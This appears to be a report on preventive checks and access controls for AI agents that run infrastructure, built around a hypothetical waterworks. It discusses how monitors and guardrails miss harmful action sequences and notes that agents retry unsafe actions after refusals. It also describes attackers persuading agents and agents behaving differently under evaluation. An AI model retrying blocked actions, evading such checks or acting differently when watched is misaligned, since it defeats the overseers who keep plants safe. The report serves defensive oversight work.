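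Both problems have at least partial remedies. Reddy and colleagues added fixed gates to similar airline tasks. The gates read the booking records instead of relying on the conversation, and they raised the success rate. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while no version without them succeeded more than once in 16.

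Explaining a refusal can also reduce repeated attempts at an unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that a record's version had changed, and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When the message named the condition that had failed and gave its current value, they retried after 1.6%.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested a check that blocks actions and also guides the agent to a permitted way to finish its task. The guidance greatly increased the share of tasks that some models completed, and it did not weaken security. One recent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had almost nothing to gain because it already completed nearly all its tasks when the check only blocked actions. The difficulty that Sah and colleagues found may therefore stem more from their small models than from blocking itself.

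In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, a guardrail cut unsafe completions only from 37.8% to 33.3% of tasks and left the share completed safely unchanged at 62.2%. An operator can't judge a check by whether the agent finishes its work, because in *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of agents doing office-style work on files, 70.65% of completed runs were unsafe.

### Harm from acceptable steps

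Even a check that judges every action correctly on its own can miss harm that comes from a combination. *SEAM* (2026) is a set of computer tasks built around this problem. It defines them by the condition

*harm(instruction) = false and harm(each screen) = false, but harm(instruction and all screens together) = true*

For instance, one page might record that a customer has a nut allergy, and another might list nuts among the ingredients of a meal. Neither page looks alarming on its own, nor does the button that confirms the order, so an agent has to connect the two facts to recognize the harm. Each task also has a harmless version with one fact changed, so an agent can't score well just by refusing everything.

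A large pump motor heats up each time it starts, so its maker might allow only four starts an hour. An agent that starts the pump every ten minutes sends six commands an hour, which exceeds the limit even though each command would be fine alone. A check that counts the starts can refuse the fifth in an hour, and Schneider's theorem allows a monitor to enforce this kind of rule. The count has to include every agent and person who can start the pump, because otherwise two agents could exceed the limit together while each stays within it.

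Some sequences of commands become dangerous before any limit is broken. Suppose a pumping station receives 200 cubic metres of water an hour and has room for another 50, and its pump takes 20 minutes to restart. If the agent stops the pump, the station is still within its limits a moment later, so a check that covers only the next state allows the command. But about 67 cubic metres will arrive before the pump can run again, so an overflow is already unavoidable. The check has to predict at least as far ahead as a correction would take.

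When a preventive check evaluates a command, the agent hasn't yet decided what to do next, and checking every possible continuation quickly becomes impractical. With 50 possible commands, there are about 312 million sequences of five, which would take about 43 hours to check at half a millisecond each. It is more practical to check whether the command would leave at least one safe way forward, such as handing the station to its conventional controller. In the pump example, the command would have left none.

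Checks that follow a whole run often react late. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) describes one that blocked at least one step in 98% of unsafe runs, compared with 23% for the agent software's own protection. But its first block came 53% of the way through the run on average, and within the first quarter in only 8% of runs. An operator could accept this delay if the early steps only read data, but not if one of them opened a breaker. These figures describe unsafe runs, so they don't give a rate of false blocks.

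A check can also use records of earlier runs to estimate where a current one is heading. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which warned of violations up to about 16 seconds ahead in driving scenarios, without false alarms. It needs records of many past runs from the same setting, which a utility with a new agent wouldn't have. None of these methods can recognise a harmful combination that nobody has described and that doesn't appear in past records.

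### Why infrastructure may be easier to check

Supporters of prevention can reply that much of this evidence comes from open-ended office and programming work. A coding agent can write any program, while a switching agent may need only a few types of command, such as the four in Rafy's design. Physical limits are also easier to express as rules than office policies are, because checking whether a line can carry 90 MW doesn't require interpreting a customer's request to "clean up my account".

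Anthropic's results support part of this reply. In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A check on line ratings doesn't depend on user consent, because an overload is unacceptable no matter who asked for it.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports on two detectors at SWaT, a working water-treatment plant built for research. The detectors compared the plant's behaviour with invariants and raised no false alarms during normal operation. According to the paper, false alarms could still occur, and the low rate depends on complete and well-tuned invariants. The paper also doesn't count an alarm from a valve that is slow to open as false, since the detector can't tell a fault from an attack. If a preventive check blocked commands for the same reason,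 the operator would have to deal with the disruption whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

The SWaT detectors raised alarms rather than blocking an AI agent's commands, so their result applies only partly to preventive checks. It suggests that a false-block rate far below 1% is realistic when the rules describe a well-understood process in its normal state. The argument is weaker when the rules are right but the data are wrong, as with the overstated line ratings in Rafy's tests. It also doesn't cover agents that write maintenance orders or update equipment records, because those are office tasks even at a utility.

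Operators can measure false blocks on their own equipment more easily than missed dangers. If a check handles N safe commands without a false block, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false-block rate is below 3 ÷ N. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe commands, or a month at the earlier example's 1,000 setpoint changes a day. During that month, the check can run alongside the existing controls without blocking anything.

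To show that a preventive check misses fewer than 1% of harmful commands, engineers have to test it on about 300 harmful commands without a miss. A well-run plant won't produce that many, so they have to invent them in a simulator, and the result depends on whether they thought of the right ones.

### When a false block is dangerous

When a check wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. Anthropic's system gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it try another way, then hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same arrangement could work for much of what a utility does. If a check wrongly blocks an agent from lowering a pump's speed to save energy, the pump uses a little more electricity until someone looks at it.

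Whether to block a suspicious command depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the command is harmful. Blocking is the better choice when

*p × harm if released > (1 − p) × cost of a false block*

In the earlier example, only about 1% of blocked commands were harmful, so blocking makes sense if a harmful command would do at least about 100 times as much harm as a false block. A flooded electrical room is easily 100 times worse than losing a few minutes of an engineer's time. But if the command would start a standby pump during a storm, blocking it could cause the flood that the check is meant to prevent. If a false block would do as much harm as a harmful command, blocking makes sense only when the command is more likely to be harmful than not.

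False blocks may also be more common in an emergency. Engineers tune a check under ordinary conditions, but in a storm the plant reaches states that rarely occur under those conditions. Operators also have less time to review blocked commands, and the agent may need to send many commands quickly.

A strict rule can also block commands that would make an unsafe grid safer. Rafy's check releases a command only if the predicted next state satisfies every invariant. Suppose a line rated for 100 MW is carrying 120 MW, and the agent proposes a change in generation that would reduce this to 105 MW. The line would still be over its limit, so the check would refuse the command and leave the line at 120 MW. Rafy's tests with wrong ratings and demand readings excluded cases where the grid was already unsafe, so they don't show how often this would happen.

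An operator can write a separate rule for such cases, which releases a command if it reduces an existing violation and doesn't cause a new one. The check then no longer guarantees that every released command leaves the grid within its limits, but it lets the agent relieve an overloaded line.

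## Preventive controls for an infrastructure operator

An operator has to choose a separate safeguard for each kind of action an agent takes, because wrongly blocking one action may waste a little electricity while wrongly blocking another may flood a pumping station. In a hypothetical example, a water utility supplies 20,000 people from one treatment works. Large pumps lift the water into a storage tank, and a small dosing pump adds chlorine. An AI agent reads the tank level, demand forecast and electricity price, then proposes about 40 changes in pump speed and four changes in chlorine dose a day.

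### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A plant operator also has to consider how quickly an action could cause harm, because that determines whether anyone could intervene in time. The table leaves out likelihood, which the utility can't estimate until it has tested the agent.

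| Action | Can staff undo it? | Time to harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand, rank inspections | Yes | Weeks | Log only |
| Change a pump's speed | Yes, until the tank overflows | About three hours | Pre-execution check |
| Change the chlorine dose | Not once the water reaches customers | 40 minutes | Pre-execution check, then human approval |
| Close the valve on the main pipe | No, if the pipe bursts | Seconds | No access |
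| Change alarm limits, controller programs, or the agent's own permissions or log | Only if someone notices | Unpredictable | No access |

Forecasts and rankings need only a log because they don't move equipment and staff can ignore a bad one. A wrong pump speed can overflow the tank, but engineers can easily write an automatic check on the predicted water level. The right chlorine dose is harder to write as a rule because it depends on that day's water quality, so a person approves each dose that passes the automatic check. Four approvals a day, at five minutes each, take 20 minutes. Approving every pump change as well would take more than three hours.

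The operator blocks the agent from controlling the main valve because closing it too fast sends a pressure wave along the pipe. A conventional controller closes it slowly instead, in a sequence that engineers have tested. The operator also blocks the agent from changing alarm limits, since a wrong limit does no harm until the alarm is needed.

An action's class can change with the state of the plant. The tank in the earlier example had room for three hours of excess water, but it would overflow in half an hour if it had only 100 cubic metres to spare. The utility could switch control of the pumps from the agent to a conventional level controller when spare capacity falls that low.

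Any limit on chlorine has to apply to the resulting dose, not just to each change, because small changes can add up. Engineers can program the dosing controller to reject, for example, any dose outside 1.2 to 1.8 milligrams per litre. In February 2021, someone changed the sodium hydroxide setting at a waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator noticed and reversed it. Officials blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. In either case, a limit on sodium hydroxide in the controller would have stopped the change.

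Under the May guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An attacker who can persuade an agent to raise the dose can probably also persuade it that the change is too small to need human approval.

Under that guidance, the agent shouldn't control chlorine at all. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA and ASD's ACSC also tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and conventional controllers have matched chlorine to water flow for decades. The utility could reasonably let the agent control pumps but only advise on dosing. The May guidance is mainly about IT, but a mistake at a waterworks can have worse consequences than one in an IT system.

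### Limiting what the agent can reach

The agent should have only the privileges its task requires. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, shows that an operator can set separate read and write permissions for each data point in a PLC. The agent could then read the tank level and write the speeds of pumps 1 to 4, but not write to the high-level alarm in the same controller.

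Zero trust is an approach to network security in which nobody gets access just for being inside the network. The system judges each request by who is making it, the circumstances and the risk, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The guide mainly covers human attackers, but the assumption applies to AI agents too, because an agent with valid credentials may be following an attacker's instructions.

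CISA warns that copying zero trust from IT to OT wholesale is neither reasonable nor feasible. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so an old PLC may obey any well-formed message, whoever sent it. The operator therefore has to enforce per-point permissions in a gateway in front of the PLC, and the agent must have no other route to the PLC. Where newer equipment allows it, the guide generally prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody has altered it. If the certificates expire, unencrypted messages can still get through, so the plant can keep running.

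The gateway should authorise every command when it arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system that checks permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker use an approval that is no longer valid. An honest agent could make the same kind of mistake. If it gets access to pump 4 at nine o'clock and a repair crew starts work on the pump at ten, a system that relies on the earlier approval would let the agent start the pump with people beside it. (The crew should also lock the pump's power supply, as they would without an agent.)

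For a dose change, the utility can use what the guidance calls a just-in-time credential, which exists only for a short time and a particular purpose. When an operator approves 1.6 milligrams per litre, the system could issue the agent a credential that allows only that dose and expires after ten minutes.

The guidance also recommends isolating agents from one another. The utility could use one agent for pumps and another for dosing, with separate credentials, so that an attacker who manipulates one doesn't control both. Neither agent should be able to write to the logs or change its own privileges. CISA adds that control systems and safety systems belong in separate network segments, and that each segment should be able to keep running when its outside connections fail. The utility therefore can't depend on a vendor's cloud service to run its pumps.

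Strict access control can be dangerous in an emergency. If the permission server fails during a flood, the person on duty must still be able to start a pump. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the usual controls, expire soon after use and leave a detailed record. The agent must never be able to use such an account, so the credential could be kept on a card in a sealed box in the control room.

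### How protections combine

Engineers in process plants use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often harm will get past several safeguards. They estimate how often a dangerous situation begins and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

*harmful events a year = dangerous situations a year × chance safeguard 1 fails × chance safeguard 2 fails*

Suppose the agent proposes ten pump changes a year that would overflow the tank into the electrical room. Suppose also that the pre-execution check misses one in ten of them, and that a float switch wired directly to the pumps' power supply fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows is then 10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years. All three inputs are assumptions, but IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety systems in process plants, lets engineers claim a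 failure rate no better than about one in ten for a safeguard in the ordinary control system.

This multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the utility saves money by replacing the float switch with a cut-off that uses the same level sensor as the check, and that this sensor reads too low one time in 20. When it does, the check predicts there is room in the tank and the cut-off never acts. The faulty readings alone would let through 10 × 1/20 = 0.5 overflows a year, or one every two years.

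| Arrangement | Overflows a year | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|
| Check and float switch fail independently | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Check and cut-off share a sensor that is wrong 1 time in 20 | 0.51 | 2 years |
| Check uses that sensor, but the float switch is separate | 0.0145 | 69 years |
| As above, but the float switch fails 1 time in 20 | 0.0725 | 14 years |

The shared sensor could be even more dangerous than the table suggests, because the agent reads it too. When the sensor reads too low, the agent has a good reason to speed up the pumps, so it is more likely to propose a dangerous change. If low readings cause five of the ten dangerous proposals, all five get past both safeguards and the utility has about five overflows a year, which would cost much more than a separate float switch.

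How often staff test the switch also matters. Suppose a float switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it, so the switch is out of order about 1% of the time. If they test it every five years, a fault lasts about two and a half years and the figure is 5%, as in the last line of the table.

Human approval can count as another layer, but a weak one. If control-room staff approved a quarter of the dangerous pump changes, and their mistakes were independent of the other failures, approval would reduce overflows from one in 100 years to one in about 400 years. A quarter is about the share that Hossain and colleagues found with their best display. Approval would add almost nothing if the staff judged the request by the same faulty level reading.

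The May guidance suggests having several agents agree before any of them takes a moderately risky action. But three agents that run on the same model and read the same sensor will often make the same mistake, so the utility should count them as one safeguard at most.

Layer-of-protection analysis was developed for equipment faults and human errors, which happen more or less at random. An attacker can wait for a faulty sensor, or make the agent try hundreds of variations until one gets through. The ten dangerous proposals a year could then become ten an hour. A limit on the number of commands gives staff more time to notice, and the float switch still works however many commands the agent sends.

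### Deploying the agent in stages

The utility can't know that the agent will make only ten dangerous proposals a year until it has watched the agent work. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment set aside for testing, moving to more realistic systems, and entering production only after enough testing elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it again after failures. For the water utility, the two pieces of advice could produce these stages:

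1. The agent controls a simulated waterworks. Engineers can run thousands of situations in a day, including storms, burst pipes and faulty sensors.
2. The agent sends commands to a real PLC connected to a simulated tank, an arrangement called hardware in the loop. This can reveal mistakes that a simulation misses, such as a controller that reads a speed of "60" as 6% because it expects a number out of 1,000.
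3. The agent reads live data from the real works, but its proposals go only to a log. The check judges each proposal, and engineers look for mistakes by both.
4. The agent advises the operators, who enter any commands themselves.
5. The agent controls one pump within a narrow range on weekday shifts, and later more pumps at more times.

The guidance warns that AI agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The third stage helps with this because the agent receives the same data and instructions as it would in service, with nothing to show that its commands aren't carried out. But the plant doesn't respond to those commands, so the simulations have to test how the agent deals with the results of its own mistakes.

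Each stage must include enough actions to support a conclusion. To be 95% confident that the agent makes harmful proposals at a rate below p, the utility needs n harmless proposals in a row, where

*(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p*

As with false blocks, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 actions without a failure. At 40 pump changes a day, that is about two years. A single failure would raise the number of actions needed to about 47,000.

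Those actions also have to be representative of the agent's future work. Thirty thousand small adjustments in mild weather are poor evidence of what the agent will do when a main bursts. If the vendor replaces the model before the two years end, which it may, the count restarts from zero.

Independent safeguards make this burden much lighter because each part can be tested separately. Ten dangerous proposals among 14,600 pump changes a year is a rate of 1 in 1,460. Showing that the agent does no worse takes about 4,400 changes without a dangerous proposal, or 110 days. About 30 realistic dangerous commands, all blocked, are enough to show that the check misses fewer than one in ten. The float switch has its own test records. By contrast, the utility would have to operate for 300 years without an overflow to show directly that overflows happen less than once in 100 years. Separate testing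 works only if the parts fail independently, so engineers still have to trace the wiring and data to find anything the safeguards share.

CISA recommends a formal management-of-change process, in which engineers, safety specialists and operating staff review each change and someone makes a full backup immediately before and after it. After deployment, the utility should use this process for each new model version, new tool or new rule in the check. The vendor will often release new versions faster than the utility can review them, so the utility needs the right to stay on the version it has tested.

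### When the check refuses or fails

The May guidance recommends that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Stopping the agent is usually safe, but stopping the equipment may not be. If the dosing pump stops, people may receive water without enough disinfectant. Leaving it at its last speed can be dangerous too, because the dose depends on how much water is flowing:

*dose = chlorine added per hour ÷ water flow per hour*

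A safe fallback for chlorine dosing has to keep adjusting to the flow of water. At a flow of 200 cubic metres an hour, 300 grams of chlorine an hour gives a dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre. If the flow halves and the dosing pump keeps the same speed, the dose doubles to 3 milligrams per litre. A conventional controller can measure the flow and adjust the pump to hold the last dose an engineer approved, and a separate switch can cut power to the dosing pump if the water stops flowing. For the main pumps, the fallback can be a level controller that starts them when the tank level is low and stops them when it is high.

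When the check refuses a command, it should give the agent the reason and allow a limited number of retries. After three refusals in a row, for example, the fallback takes over and staff get one alarm. The fallback should start from the pump's actual speed, since a sudden jump could damage the pipes. A person should decide when the agent gets control back. Otherwise, control might pass between the agent and the fallback every few minutes while the cause of the refusals remains.

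If the check crashes, the gateway should refuse all the agent's commands but still accept the staff's. The float switch and the limits in the controllers apply to both, so staff working in a hurry still have some protection. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that operators' safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system. The utility can practise by switching off the check on a quiet morning, with staff standing by, and timing how long the fallback takes to gain control.

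Signs of an attack may call for a stronger response. In CISA's example, an intruder has reached the safety network, and shutting the plant down in time can limit the damage to financial loss. If the compromised machine is a disconnected engineering computer, the operator may choose to keep the plant running. A waterworks should work out in advance how long it can shut down before its tank is empty, because firefighters and hospitals need the water.

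### Sector rules

Most of this guidance is voluntary, but some operators also have binding duties. *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026) summarises several sets of cyber security rules that New York adopted for water and energy in 2026. Drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must report cyber incidents within 24 hours and vulnerabilities within 48. They have until January 1, 2027 to meet most of the other requirements, including an incident response plan and a vulnerability analysis. They must review the analysis every year and within 30 days of a major change to their infrastructure.

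Only systems that serve more than 50,000 people have to monitor and log their network activity. If the example utility were in New York, it would have to report an incident but wouldn't have to keep the network logs that might explain it. The same would be true of most systems under these rules. According to The Record, when the state proposed the rules, it counted 318 publicly owned systems above the lower threshold and only 37 above the higher one.

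New York's rules for public wastewater plants come closer to preventive controls. From March 11, 2027, these plants must have written procedures for access control and must separate or secure the connections between OT and IT. Under rules that take effect on June 1, 2027, with 180 days to comply, electric, gas and other regulated utilities must limit users' access privileges and keep audit trails for at least three years. None of the duties Copeland and colleagues describe is specific to AI agents. In the US electricity sector, the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards require owners of important grid systems to control electronic access and configuration changes.

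Montana's requirements for AI in infrastructure are modest. A section of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to write a risk management policy after deploying a critical AI system that controls all or part of a facility. The original bill would also have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An operator needs that ability anyway, because the fallbacks for the pumps and the dosing depend on it.

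In the European Union, how a utility designs its systems may affect whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to its agent from December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the critical-infrastructure category covers only AI that directly protects the infrastructure, and only operators designated by their governments as critical entities. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as an example of a high-risk system. It excludes software that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

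By that reasoning, an agent that only saves energy on pumping may fall outside the category if a separate float switch prevents overflows. An agent that controls chlorine dosing is more likely to fall within it, because a failure there would endanger health. The guidelines are a draft, so a utility shouldn't base a purchase on one example.

### What a small utility can ask of a vendor

A utility with five employees won't write its own pre-execution check. It can still protect itself when it signs the contract, which is when it has the most influence over the vendor. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend several terms that would suit it:

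- The vendor explains which features use AI, how they work and where the models run.
- It tells customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action.
- The product can work on site, or at least without a constant internet connection.
- The utility decides when to switch AI features on or off.
- The utility controls where its plant data goes and whether the vendor may train models on it.

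Based on the controls described earlier, the contract should also require the vendor to supply a separate credential for each agent, permissions for individual data points, a log the agent can't alter, and advance notice of new model versions. The vendor should also show how well its check caught dangerous commands and how many safe ones it blocked. European operators can require vendors to meet the high-risk standards in their purchasing documents, and McCann FitzGerald notes that operators don't have to reveal whether a government has designated them as critical.

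Vendors can gather test evidence much faster than a single small customer can. If an agent makes 40 pump changes a day at each of 50 waterworks, it produces 30,000 changes in 15 days. But another town's pumps and pipes may behave differently, so a utility still has to run the agent on its own data before it relies on the combined results. Several small utilities could also share an engineer who reviews vendors' evidence and sets the limits for each plant.

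New York State funds some of this work, with grants of $50,000 for cyber security assessments and up to $100,000 for upgrades, according to The Record. A small utility would probably do best to spend first on range limits in its controllers, a separate float switch and a tested manual procedure, since these also protect against human mistakes. If a vendor refuses the main terms, the utility can use the product for advice only or keep its conventional controllers.

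### Which monitoring must remain

The safeguards above rely on estimates that can become wrong, so the utility has to keep measuring. The most useful number is the count of dangerous proposals, including those the check blocked. If the agent normally makes ten a year, the utility should expect two or three in a quarter. Eight in one quarter would happen by chance less than once in 200 quarters, so it would be good evidence that the agent, the plant or an attacker's behaviour had changed. The utility should then limit the agent to giving advice again until it finds the reason. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend prioritising the review of cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused a request.

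The utility also needs readings from the plant, because the blocked proposals don't show what the check missed. A chlorine analyser downstream of the dosing point can reveal a bad dose that both the check and the operator accepted. It has to respond quickly enough to meet the time condition. If the water takes 40 minutes to reach the first customer and the analyser takes five minutes to respond, staff have 35 minutes to decide what to do and stop the flow. A weekly laboratory sample can reveal a slow error in the analyser, but it is too infrequent to protect customers from a sudden overdose.

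CISA describes two ways to detect unusual behaviour in OT. Baseline-based detection learns what is normal from past data, so it needs a learning period that covers every way the plant operates. A system that learned only in summer might raise alarms all winter. Specification-based detection uses a description of what the plant is allowed to do, such as a rule that the dosing pump never runs while the main pumps are off. It suits a new agent better because it needs no history, though someone has to write the description. With either method, CISA advises operators to be careful about letting detection software block actions, because it could interrupt work that safety depends on. For most alerts at the waterworks, raising an alarm and switching to the fallback would be safer than shutting equipment down.

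Permissions need monitoring too. The utility should regularly compare the agent's actual access with the list it approved, and retest whether the agent can get around its safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends tracking changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations, so that operators can switch to a fallback in time. It also warns that agents can keep their access after an organisation has stopped using them. When the utility retires the pump agent, someone has to cancel its credentials and remove its connection to the gateway. Otherwise, an unmonitored account could still change the speed of pump 4.
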